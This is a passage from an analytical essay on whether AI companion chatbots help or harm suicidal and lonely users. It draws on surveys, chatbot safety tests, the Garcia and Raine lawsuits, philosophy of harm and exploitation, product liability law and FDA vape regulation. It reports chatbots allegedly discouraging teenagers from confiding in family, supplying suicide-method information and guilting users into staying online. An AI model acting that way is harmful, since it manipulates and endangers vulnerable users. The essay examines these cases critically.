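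Detection errors add to the uncertainty. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but it gives no error rates. Suppose 0.1% of users really had such conversations, and the system caught 80% of them but wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, and nearly half of those would be false alarms.

To compare rates fairly, researchers could ask random samples of users and similar non-users whether they had suicidal thoughts in the past week, and whom they told. Even then, other differences between the groups could explain a difference in rates, and the rates wouldn't show whether people were better or worse off after telling ChatGPT.

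### Thirty students who credited Replika

Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika in late 2021. Thirty of them (3%) volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. The abstract describes this as halting their suicidal thoughts, but someone can decide against an attempt and still have the thoughts.

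These accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but they can't show how many lives Replika saved, because nobody can be sure what the students would have done without it. In Rodriguez's survey, only 11% of people who had ever had suicidal thoughts had attempted suicide, so some of the thirty might not have made an attempt even without Replika. The thirty also felt about as much social support as the other students, so some of them probably had someone else they could have told.

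The study had no control group. Because the thirty brought up the subject themselves, we don't know how many of the 1,006 had been suicidal, so we can't tell whether Replika helped most of those who had or only a few. The study missed anyone who had died, and it also excluded people who had quickly given up on Replika, since participants had to have used it for more than a month. Replika at the time included scripts by clinical psychologists and referred users to crisis lines when they typed certain keywords, so the result may not apply to other companions.

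Later evidence is mixed. In Varadarajan's survey, 107 people said it was very or extremely important that AI help them stay safe from suicidal or self-harm urges, and 61% of them said it did so often or almost every time. These are again self-reports without a control group, but everyone answered the question, including people AI hadn't helped.

The same survey found that people with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit from AI as other participants, but more harm. Two-thirds of those who had actively thought about killing themselves said a chatbot had normalised a harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief, compared with 44% of those who hadn't. This difference may arise because more distressed people have different conversations with chatbots, or remember them differently. In the study of Replika users' Reddit posts, expressions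 of suicidal thoughts increased relative to those of people who didn't post about AI. Randomised trials can't resolve the disagreement yet because, as Varadarajan and colleagues point out, they tend to exclude people at high risk.

### How chatbots answer in tests

Van Meter, Wheaton and colleagues (2025), in *The Goldilocks Zone*, came close to directly comparing AI tools with search engines. In early 2024, they took ten suicide-related queries they had already tried on search engines and entered each one three times into five AI tools. Of the 150 responses, 79% were supportive, but only 24% gave a crisis line's number. About 5% contained harmful content, all of it from Microsoft's Copilot and mostly in links to other websites. Search engines typically did show a crisis line, but they often returned harmful links when the query didn't include the word "suicide". For some queries, a chatbot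 was probably safer than a search engine but less likely to tell people where to get help.

Chatbots have changed a great deal since 2024. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, tested five models in March 2026 with 30 questions that clinicians had rated by risk. They asked each question 100 times through the ordinary consumer website and 100 times through the interface that developers use to build their own apps:

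| Clinicians' risk rating | Direct answers, consumer website | Direct answers, developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| High | 48.4% | 80.1% |

Direct answers can be appropriate for some of the lower-risk questions, which ask for help with suicidal thoughts. But the clinicians considered direct answers to the questions in the table dangerous, so a companion app built through the developer interface may be much less safe than the consumer version of the same model unless its makers add their own safeguards.

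These were single questions, whereas people in crisis may hint at what they mean or reveal it gradually. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026) reports that most chatbots now offer crisis resources when researchers pose as suicidal teenagers, and that they have become better at responding to explicit statements. But in one test with a fictional 13-year-old, 44% of responses were harmful. Another review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026), found that general-purpose chatbots were unreliable at intermediate levels of risk, and that those designed with clinicians did better.

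OpenAI tested its updated GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. By the company's standards, 91% of the responses were acceptable, compared with 77% for the previous version. This comparison doesn't show whether the new model is better than a friend or a crisis line. The clinicians who reviewed responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

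*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) compared how 17 therapists and several chatbots responded to the same two scripted scenarios, one of which involved suicidal thoughts. On average, the therapists asked for more detail 6.6 times and made 3.0 suggestions, while the chatbots asked 3.4 times and made 7.4 suggestions. In a crisis, a helper needs to ask questions to find out how much danger the person is in. However, the study tested chatbots from 2024, and the therapists typed their replies to a fixed script. There seem to be no similar tests of friends or forums, although people confide in friends and family far more often than in therapists.

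### An imperfect answer or none

For someone who would otherwise tell nobody, a kind reply with a crisis line's number is very likely better than silence. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected accounts from 53 people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis, though only four described being actively suicidal. About a third had no access to a professional or peer at the time. After talking to the chatbot, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. One called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" to the next morning, when they could ring their therapist.

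We don't know how many of these users would have talked to someone without the chatbot. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot repeatedly suggested it, and one found the suggestions frustrating. For some people, a chatbot that only gives a phone number may therefore be little better than no reply.

The main objection is that a chatbot can also keep people from telling anyone else. It might openly discourage them, as some families allege in lawsuits over deaths, or just make it easier to put off a difficult conversation. Someone who confides in a chatbot to avoid burdening her sister won't find out whether her sister would have minded. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help.

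Research on earlier technology is mixed. *Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use* reports that British mental health patients who had gone online about suicide were more likely than other patients to have told someone. But it also mentions two studies in which young people who went online for help were less likely to tell anyone offline.

A chatbot can encourage some users to confide in another person and discourage others. Suppose it persuades 20% of those who would otherwise have told nobody. If 23 out of 100 users would have told nobody, as in Rodriguez's survey, 4.6 more people confide in someone. The chatbot still reduces the total number who confide if it deters more than about 6% of the other 77. If 48 would have told nobody, the gain is 9.6 people, and the chatbot can deter up to about 18% of the other 52 before the total falls. The 20% is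 invented, and nobody has measured either effect well.

Counting how many people confide in someone also doesn't measure what happens when they do. In Rodriguez's survey, parents got the lowest average rating of any group (3.52), and their ratings varied most. A teenager with hostile parents may be right to tell a chatbot first. But for someone about to attempt suicide, even a short delay in reaching a person who can help could be fatal.

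Chatbots can also help people decide whom to tell, so the choice isn't only between today's chatbots and silence. In Varadarajan's survey, people whose chatbots more often suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. Suggestions to seek professional or crisis support had no clear association with contacting anyone. The first result might just mean that people with supportive friends mention them, which prompts the chatbot to suggest them. Researchers could find out by having a chatbot give every participant a crisis line's number and offer a randomly chosen half help with writing to a friend.

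## Whether "they would have been no better off" answers a charge of harm

Two of the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths show how a company might defend itself by arguing that the teenager was suicidal before he opened the app, or that he would have found something just as bad elsewhere. Philosophers disagree about whether the chatbot harmed him if that is true. The company may have done something wrong even if the chatbot didn't harm him.

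### The two lawsuits

According to his mother's allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), Sewell Setzer III started using Character.AI at 14 and mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*. He quit basketball, spent more time alone in his room and wrote that he couldn't go a day without the character he felt he had fallen in love with. A therapist who didn't know about the chatbot blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. He found it five days later, exchanged a few last messages with the character and killed himself.

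His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google. The defendants argued mainly that the chatbot's output was protected speech and that Character.AI was a service, so product liability law didn't apply. They also denied owing Sewell any legal duty. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so her ruling doesn't establish that the chatbot caused his death. The law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this may give plaintiffs false hope.

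In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle this case and several others, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties reached the agreement before any jury had considered how Sewell would have fared without the app.

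Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI put user engagement ahead of safety.

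OpenAI replied that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death. It said Adam had told the chatbot that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Claims Journal, 2025). According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), he had also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people around him, and OpenAI says he reported being ignored. The company added that he got detailed information about suicide from another AI platform and a website.

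The last of these arguments comes closest to a substitution defence, because it suggests that he could have got the same information without ChatGPT. The argument from earlier distress is weaker than it may seem, because most people who have suicidal thoughts never attempt suicide. His history raises the chance that he would have died anyway, but doesn't make it likely. American courts also generally hold that someone who injures an unusually fragile person is responsible for the full injury, even if a sturdier person would have been unharmed.

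*Raine* is still pending. In February 2026 a California court placed it in a group of twelve similar suits (National Law Review, 2026, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*). By July there were about two dozen, and lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In October eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

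### Worse off than otherwise

On the *counterfactual comparative account*, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it:

**harm of an event = how well the person's life would have gone without it − how well it actually goes**

If the result is negative, the event benefited them. A companion's net effect is the average of this result over its users, with the sign reversed.

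This account explains why an operation that hurts and leaves a scar needn't harm the patient overall, and why death can harm someone who feels nothing afterwards. It also gives harms a size, so losing a leg counts as a greater harm than losing a toe.

The main objection is *pre-emption*, where one cause produces a result that another would otherwise have produced. A traveller drinks from a flask that an enemy has poisoned, and he dies at noon. If he hadn't drunk, a second enemy would have shot him dead at noon. He is no worse off than he would have been without the poison, so on this account the poisoner didn't harm him. The second enemy didn't harm him either, because he never fired. The account therefore implies that nobody harmed a man who was murdered, which seems absurd.

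Justin Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, argues that the account survives this objection and several others. A defender can accept that the poison left the traveller no worse off and still call the poisoner a murderer. We would then condemn him for what he did and intended, rather than for making the traveller worse off.

Neil Feit (2015) suggests in *Plural Harm* that several events can together harm someone even if none does so alone. The traveller would have lived if there had been neither poison nor gunman, so the two together harmed him. Alastair Norcross (2005) argues in *Harming in Context* that a claim of harm always compares what happened with some alternative, and that the conversational context determines which. When we say the poisoner harmed the traveller, we compare what happened with a journey on which nobody tried to kill him.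 Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg (2019) conclude in *The Preemption Problem* that none of the attempts to rescue the account works.

Other philosophers define harm differently. In *Harm to Others* (1984), a book about which acts the criminal law may forbid, Joel Feinberg counts an act as a harm for this purpose only if it both sets back someone's interests and wrongs them. In *The Metaphysics of Harm* (2008), Matthew Hanser argues that to suffer harm is to lose a basic good, such as sight or the use of one's limbs, whatever would have happened otherwise. On this view, the traveller suffered harm because he lost his life. In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), Ben Bradley argues that no definition of harm does everything we want, and that philosophers should use other concepts instead.

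### A user who would have found a harmful forum

Suppose a man loses his job and starts talking to a chatbot every night. It encourages him to cut off his friends, and a few months later he has a breakdown. Without the chatbot, he would have joined a forum whose members encouraged the same thing, and he would have had the same breakdown.

| View | Did the chatbot harm him? |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual comparative account | No, because he would have been just as badly off |
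| Feit | Not by itself, but the chatbot and the forum's being there did so together |
| Norcross | Yes compared with a decent chatbot, no compared with the forum |
| Feinberg | It may have wronged him, but whether it set back his interests depends on the comparison |
| Hanser | Yes, if his mental health is a basic good, because he lost it |
| Bradley | Better to describe what happened without the word "harm" |

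Feit's answer is awkward here, because the forum's members never spoke to this man. Hanser's fits most people's first reaction, but it makes it harder to credit a chatbot with preventing something worse. On Hanser's answer, if the forum would have driven the man to suicide, the chatbot still harmed him, although he is much better off than he would have been. Bradley's advice is probably the most useful for a safety assessment. An assessor can report that the man did about as badly as he would have on the forum and much worse than he would have with a better chatbot, and let others decide whether to call this harm.

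The result of the counterfactual account also depends on which event we imagine removing. Without the chatbot, the man would have gone to the forum, but without the message telling him to drop his friends, he would still have been talking to the chatbot, which would have sent him some other message. If that message had been harmless and he had kept his friends, the one he received harmed him even on the strictest version of the account. The company can't use the forum to excuse the message unless he would have gone there if he hadn't received it.

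Pre-emption also requires a backup cause that would almost certainly have done the damage. The gunman in the traveller example meets this requirement by assumption. If there was only a 30% chance that the man would have found the forum and had the same breakdown, and he would otherwise have been fine, the chatbot increased his chance of a breakdown from 30% to 100%. A company relying on the forum therefore needs evidence of how likely people like him are to end up there, not just evidence that such forums exist.

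American courts have dealt with a case like the traveller's. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a bridge in New Hampshire, grabbed a power company's wire to save himself and was electrocuted. The court held that his likely fate without the current mattered. If the fall would have killed him, the company had taken very little from him, and if it would have left him disabled, the damages should reflect the life he would have had. But the boy was already falling, and it is much less certain what would have happened to someone who might have searched for a forum next month.

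### Better than nothing, but still exploited

A company may be exploiting a user even if its AI companion leaves her better off than she would have been without it. In *Exploitation* (1996), Alan Wertheimer discusses deals that benefit both sides but seem unfair to one of them. For example, a tow-truck driver finds a motorist stranded in a blizzard and charges her $1,000 for a job that normally costs $100. She gladly pays because she would otherwise freeze.

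Condemning the driver leads to a puzzle, because few people would blame him for staying at home, yet that would have left her worse off. Wertheimer calls the idea behind this puzzle the *non-worseness claim*: if a deal benefits both sides, both agree to it and nobody else suffers, making the deal can't be morally worse than making no deal. Matt Zwolinski (2008) uses it in *The Ethics of Price Gouging* to defend people who sell generators at high prices after a disaster. These sellers do more for the victims than the many people who sell them nothing, so it would be strange to condemn only the sellers.

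Companion companies could make the same argument. A lonely woman pays $9.99 a month for a companion, roughly the price of Character.AI's premium version, and spends time on it. If she is less lonely than she would have been without it, the company has done more for her than the firms that did nothing for her. It would be perverse to penalise the company for that while the other firms get no blame.

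The argument has several weak points. The non-worseness claim applies only if the user benefits and agreed to the deal with a reasonable idea of what she was getting. A 14-year-old can't give that kind of consent, and an adult who signs up for company hasn't obviously agreed to a chatbot that makes her feel guilty when she says goodnight. Her friends may also lose out if she sees less of them.

The company has more than two options. Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) describes a collapsing building with two children inside. A passer-by can rescue one or both of them, but either way he will lose his arms. Most people think he may stay outside, because the sacrifice is so large. But if he goes in, it would be wrong to rescue only one child when he could rescue both with the same sacrifice, even though rescuing one is clearly better for the children than rescuing none. Similarly,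 it can be acceptable to offer no companion but wrong to offer one that pleads with people to stay, when leaving out the pleading would cost the company little.

The comparison is complicated because a company may lose revenue by letting people leave, though that is a much smaller sacrifice than losing one's arms. If a better design only takes away the extra time that lonely people were manipulated into spending on the app, the company has little reason to complain about the loss.

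### What would happen, or what the person is owed

We can judge the tow-truck driver's offer against two baselines. The motorist is better off than she would be if he drove past. But if he has a duty to help stranded people for a reasonable price, she is $900 worse off than she is entitled to be. People who disagree about whether an offer is exploitative often disagree about which baseline to use.

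No company owes a stranger an AI companion, so what would happen otherwise is a sensible baseline for deciding whether to offer one. But the company's obligations to a user change once it has invited them to confide in it. A therapist doesn't have to accept every patient, but once she accepts one, she mustn't drag out the treatment to collect more fees, even if the patient couldn't have found another therapist. A company that offers emotional support plausibly has some of the same duties, such as not pretending that the chatbot is a person and not using what users confide to keep them online.

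People disagree about what users are owed, so an assessor using this baseline could get almost any result by choosing a generous or a stingy standard. Wertheimer suggests comparing a deal with the price that a competitive market would produce if neither side could take special advantage of the other. This works fairly well for towing a car but less well for companions, because competing apps might all copy the feature that keeps people talking longest. A more useful test may be whether users would choose the feature if someone explained it beforehand, when they weren't lonely.

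On either baseline, "she had nobody else to talk to" is a weaker defence than it appears. Her lack of alternatives makes a companion more beneficial to her, but it also makes her easier to exploit, just as the motorist paid $1,000 only because there was no other truck behind the first.

### Many small benefits and a few deaths

So far each comparison has concerned one person. A company may also argue that its product helps the great majority of users, even if it seriously harms a few. Suppose a companion gives each of its million users a benefit worth one extra good day of life, but ten of them die 60 years earlier than they otherwise would have.

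On an *aggregative* view, we should add up the gains and losses. A million days is about 2,740 years, and the deaths took away 600 years, so the companion does more good than harm. This view treats everyone's well-being as equally important, and governments do something similar when they decide how much to spend on safer roads. But it implies that enough slightly better evenings could outweigh any number of deaths.

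T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of addition in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his view, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject each principle that would permit it, and we should compare people's objections one at a time. In his example, a technician is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer's objection is nearly as strong as the technician's. By the same reasoning, no companion user who would lose one good day has as strong an objection as someone who would lose 60 years.

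Taken strictly, this would rule out far too much, including driving and air travel, which also kill some people while providing smaller benefits to many others. One solution, which Johann Frick defends in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), is to judge a policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky. If the risk is the same for all companion users, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 60 years, an expected loss of about a fifth of a day. Since each can expect to gain a whole day, the companion is a good bet for everyone.

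But the risk probably isn't the same for everyone. Suppose 10,000 of the million users are highly vulnerable and account for nine of the ten deaths. Every user still gains one day, but the expected loss is nearly 20 days for each vulnerable user and about half an hour for each of the others. The companion is then well worth the risk for 99% of users but not for the vulnerable 1%, who can expect to lose far more than they gain. The company can't justify that risk to them by pointing to the average. It would have to protect them or keep them off the product, as far as it can tell who they are.

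The calculation is different if a companion also prevents deaths. The people it saves have objections as strong as the people who die because of it, and Scanlon allows numbers to decide between equally strong objections. Some people would still think it worse to cause ten deaths than to fail to prevent fifteen. But even if Replika did save some of the thirty students who credited it with stopping a suicide attempt, that wouldn't excuse a death caused by a fault the company could have fixed without endangering those students.

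### A safer version of the same product

American product liability law has a test for faults of this kind. According to the third *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of the law published by the American Law Institute in 1998, a product's design is defective if a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The test compares the product with a safer version of the same product, so a manufacturer of a saw without a blade guard can't defend itself by showing that its customers would otherwise have used an axe.

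The test matters more in some states than in others. In Florida, where Garcia sued, the state's supreme court does not require plaintiffs to prove an alternative design, although they can use one as evidence. In California, where *Raine* is pending, plaintiffs can argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. They can also argue that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. If they show that the design caused the injury, the company has to justify the design, and jurors can consider whether a safer one was feasible, what it would have cost and what users would have lost.

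Both families describe faults that a safer version could avoid. Garcia complained that Character.AI didn't confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and didn't let users exclude indecent content. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about design faults like these, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Bloomberg Government reports that the Raines allege OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. The Raines also allege that OpenAI had removed a safeguard that ended such conversations. If so, an earlier version of ChatGPT might serve as the alternative design. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) summarises another family's complaint, which blames ChatGPT's behaviour after its upgrade to GPT-4o. That behaviour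 could likewise be compared with the version before the upgrade.

This test still depends on a counterfactual, but a different one. The Raines would have to show that a safer ChatGPT would probably have made a difference to Adam. OpenAI could answer that he would have ignored the safer version, as OpenAI says he ignored more than 100 suggestions to seek help, or that he would have relied on the other sources he had found. That is a legitimate argument about causation, but it is narrower than the claim that he was already suicidal, because a safer chatbot would have been responding to the same suicidal teenager.

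Car makers used to argue that they weren't responsible for injuries in crashes that their cars hadn't caused. Since *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), many American courts have held them responsible for the additional injuries that a safer design would have prevented. A user's earlier distress is like the crash. The company behind an AI companion may not have caused it, but knew that some users would already be distressed.

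Giving each outcome a score out of 10 shows how a companion can be better than the alternative and still be defective:

| What the user gets | How well she does |
|---|---|
| A hostile forum | 4 |
| The companion as the company built it | 5 |
| The companion with an affordable fix | 7 |

The companion leaves her one point better off than the forum would have, but two points worse off than she would be with the fix. The company can't offset the two-point loss with the one-point gain, because it could have provided the gain without the loss. Knox and colleagues' definition of harm, which also compares a companion with a more responsibly designed one, gives the same result.

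Substitution still matters if the fix would drive people away. A chatbot that ends the conversation whenever someone mentions suicide may look safer in a test, but if half of these users then go to the forum, its score should include what happens to them there. With the scores above, this version would average 5.5 instead of 7 if those who stay do as well as the table shows. If they got only 5 out of 10 from such an abrupt chatbot, the average would be 4.5, which is worse than leaving the companion as it was. A company that makes this argument needs to measure how many people leave and where they go.

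The substitution defence is strongest when no reasonable fix exists and the only safer option is not to sell the product. Courts have mostly been reluctant to declare a whole category of common products, such as alcohol or above-ground swimming pools, defective merely because people would be safer without it. If even a carefully designed companion made some users more isolated, whether to offer it would depend on how many others it kept from something worse, and on whether the company could justify the risk to those who would do better without it.

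## The baselines that regulators and safety ratings use

At least one American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has to consider how many people a product keeps from something worse. The FDA decides whether companies may sell new tobacco products, which have legally included e-cigarettes since 2016. Under the 2009 Tobacco Control Act, it must reject a product unless selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The people who rate, regulate and test AI companions mostly use other baselines, often without stating them.

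### Smokers who switch and teenagers who start

The Act requires the FDA to consider the whole population, including people who don't use the product. The agency has to ask whether the product makes tobacco users more likely to stop, and whether it makes other people more likely to start. In simplified form:

**net benefit = (extra smokers who switch or quit × benefit to each) − (extra people who start × harm to each)**

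The FDA has generally used tobacco-flavoured vapes as the comparator for vapes that taste of fruit or menthol. Its reasoning appears in *VDX Distro v. United States Food & Drug Administration* (2026), a decision about menthol vapes by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The FDA reasons that flavours attract teenagers and tobacco-flavoured vapes have not been shown to carry the same risk, so a flavoured vape has to help adult smokers more than a tobacco-flavoured one would.

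Suppose 6 in 100 smokers quit without a vape, 10 quit with a tobacco-flavoured vape and 11 quit with a mango one. Mango helps five more people quit than no vape does, but only one more than the tobacco flavour that smokers can already buy. The benefit to that one person has to outweigh the harm to the additional teenagers who take up mango vapes.

This comparison makes sense if smokers who can't get mango would settle for tobacco flavour. But some might go back to cigarettes, and others might buy a mango vape that the FDA never authorised. The second possibility became more likely in May 2026, when new FDA guidelines allowed for more unauthorised products, according to the Associated Press's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026).

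The FDA also looks for benefits among adults who smoke and for risks among young people. VDX, the manufacturer, argued that this ignored the population as a whole. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, because the two groups represent both sides of the test that Congress wrote. But a 17-year-old who vapes instead of smoking fits neither group well, and could easily be counted as a harm. Smoking among young adults rose after states restricted flavours, which suggests that the FDA's approach does overlook young people who would otherwise smoke.

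### What the courts have settled

In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), two companies complained that the FDA had changed its requirements after they applied to sell vaping liquids with names like "Rainbow Road". The Supreme Court unanimously rejected most of their case (Howe, *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*, 2025). The Court found the FDA's demand for a comparison with tobacco flavours consistent enough with the agency's earlier guidance. It sent back to the lower court the question of whether it mattered that the FDA had ignored the companies' plans for keeping the products away from minors.

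The Supreme Court, as quoted by the Fifth Circuit, called the public health test an "inherently comparative judgment". It meant comparisons with other new products as well as those already on sale, so the FDA doesn't have to judge every vape against cigarettes.

Courts still disagree about whether the FDA followed the right procedure in adopting its flavour rule. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled in *NicQuid v. FDA* that the agency should have published the rule and invited comments first. Another appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion nine days earlier, according to Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026). Keller and Heckman's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials* notes that the Fifth Circuit did not decide whether the FDA may consider comparative evidence at all.

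### Fruit flavours that didn't have to do better

In May 2026 the FDA authorised vapes in flavours other than tobacco and menthol for the first time. The vapes, made by Glas, stay locked until the owner proves their age with a government ID. They stop working when separated from the owner's phone, and an app makes random biometric checks. The FDA (2026) presented such age checks as an additional way for a flavoured product to meet the public health standard.

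According to ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026), a memo that the FDA released a month later showed that Glas's mango and blueberry vapes were not significantly better than a tobacco-flavoured vape at getting smokers to switch. The FDA said the flavoured vapes didn't need to be better, because young people were unlikely to use them.

Under the formula, a product that recruits almost no teenagers needs very little extra benefit for the result to be positive. But if fruit flavours add no benefit over tobacco flavour, even a few teenagers who get past the lock would make the result negative. The memo doesn't establish whether fruit flavours add any benefit, because it left out how many smokers Glas had studied, and a small study could easily miss a real advantage. In August the FDA also authorised a new Juul device with age verification, though only in tobacco and menthol, as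 CBS News' *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says* (2026) reports.

### Two models with opposite results

Researchers have tried to estimate the net effect of e-cigarettes on years of life in the United States. *Potential deaths averted in USA by replacing cigarettes with e-cigarettes* (Levy, Borland and colleagues, 2018) estimated that replacing most smoking with vaping over ten years would save tens of millions of years of life by 2100. *Quantifying population-level health benefits and harms of e-cigarette use* (Soneji, Sung and colleagues, 2018) estimated that e-cigarette use in 2014 alone would lead to the loss of about 1.5 million years of life.

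| | Levy, optimistic | Levy, pessimistic | Soneji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult smoking | Falls to about 5% in ten years | Falls to about 10% in ten years | Hardly any extra long-term quitters |
| Young people who vape | All would have smoked | Two-thirds would have smoked | 3.5 times the odds of starting to smoke |
| Harm of vaping relative to smoking | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Years of life | 86.7 million gained | 20.8 million gained | 1.5 million lost |

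The two teams asked somewhat different questions. Levy and colleagues estimated what would happen if nearly all smokers switched to e-cigarettes, while Soneji and colleagues started from how people were using e-cigarettes at the time. The much-debated harm of vaping relative to smoking explains little of the difference in their results. When Soneji and colleagues raised it from about 5% to about 50%, the loss grew only from 1.51 to 1.60 million years of life, because nearly all the harm in their model comes from young people who go on to smoke.

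Levy's results depend mainly on the assumption that smoking collapses. *Assuming ecigs will cut smoking does not prove that ecigs will save lives* (Glantz, 2017) used the same spreadsheet but had smoking fall equally fast without any vaping. This prevented 7.0 million early deaths, compared with 6.6 million in Levy's optimistic scenario, so by that comparison vaping causes 400,000 early deaths.

Levy and colleagues replied that they had meant only to show what switching could achieve, not to predict what would happen. They also doubted that taxes and media campaigns could cut smoking that far on their own, so Glantz's comparator is hypothetical too. Their reply is fair, but it means the FDA couldn't use the 6.6 million to decide whether authorising a vape would lead smokers to switch.

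Even the pessimistic scenario is fairly favorable to vaping. It assumes that 150 young people take up vaping for every 100 who would have smoked, so *s* in the break-even rule is about 0.67, while *r* is only 0.4. Matthew Peters, a respiratory physician who commented on Glantz's article, noted that girls who were 15 at the start still lose years of life in this scenario. One likely reason is that it also assumes vapers quit half as often as smokers, so they are exposed for longer.

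Soneji's results depend mainly on a different assumption, that vaping *causes* the additional smoking seen among young vapers. In the model, 168,000 of them become long-term daily smokers and lose about nine years of life each. Soneji and colleagues took the odds ratio of 3.5 from cohort studies that had adjusted for some differences between vapers and non-vapers, and they acknowledge that the link may not be causal. The model gives a 47.6% chance that vaping is beneficial overall if the odds ratio is 1, meaning no effect, but the chance is practically zero if the odds ratio is 2.

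The model's main estimate of quitting is also pessimistic. It comes mostly from observational studies, in which smokers who vaped were slightly less likely to quit. If nothing else in the model changed, vapers would have to quit about 2.5 times as often as other smokers for there to be an even chance of a net benefit. In Hajek's later trial, the e-cigarette group quit 1.8 times as often as the group given nicotine replacement. The model also counts the benefit of e-cigarettes only for smokers who had tried to quit in the past year, so it leaves out anyone who switched without planning to.

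The published margin of error, 0.92 to 2.16 million years lost, covers only uncertainty about the values of the model's inputs. It doesn't cover the possibility that the link between vaping and smoking isn't causal, so a net benefit is more plausible than the range suggests. Soneji and colleagues warn that choices about a model's structure may matter more than errors in its inputs. Anyone building a similar model for AI companions would have to make those choices with far less data on what users would otherwise do.

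### Companions rated on their own

The advocacy group Common Sense Media rates AI companions without any such model. In April 2025 it published tests of Character.AI, Nomi and Replika, done with researchers at Stanford. Testers posing as teenagers easily got sexual content and dangerous advice. The group called the risk to minors "unacceptable" and recommended that nobody under 18 use these products.

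The unstated baseline is a teenager who has no companion and comes to no harm from whatever she does instead. This baseline is fine for finding faults, since a chatbot that encourages a 14-year-old to hurt herself is faulty whatever she would otherwise have been doing. The ratings also help parents choose between chatbots. Later in 2025, the group rated the versions of Google's Gemini for children and teenagers "high risk", which is one step better. But a parent can't tell from the ratings whether a lonely daughter is safer with Replika or on TikTok.

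California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, doesn't require a comparison either. Companies that offer companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and must tell people they are talking to AI if they might otherwise be misled. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit content and must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

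These are design rules, so the implied comparison is with the same chatbot without the safeguards. That is a reasonable baseline, but the law doesn't require anyone to test whether the safeguards work. From July 2027, companies must report how many times they referred users to crisis services. A rise in that number could mean more distressed users, better detection or simply more users. The count also won't show whether anyone contacted those services.

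On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He argued that the bill might unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors, and that minors need to learn to use AI. This is an argument about the counterfactual, though it concerns the benefits children would lose rather than the worse things they might turn to.

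Two Senate bills from autumn 2025 also differ in who makes the comparison. The GUARD Act, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would forbid companies to provide AI companions to minors. It uses the same baseline as Common Sense Media. Jon Husted's CHAT Act would instead require consent from a parent, who would make the comparison and may know whether the child has friends to call. But parents often don't know what their children tell a chatbot, so they may not be well placed to judge.

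### A patient who refuses therapy

The FDA can regulate a chatbot as a medical device if its maker intends it to treat an illness. In November 2025 the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, none of which the FDA had yet authorised.

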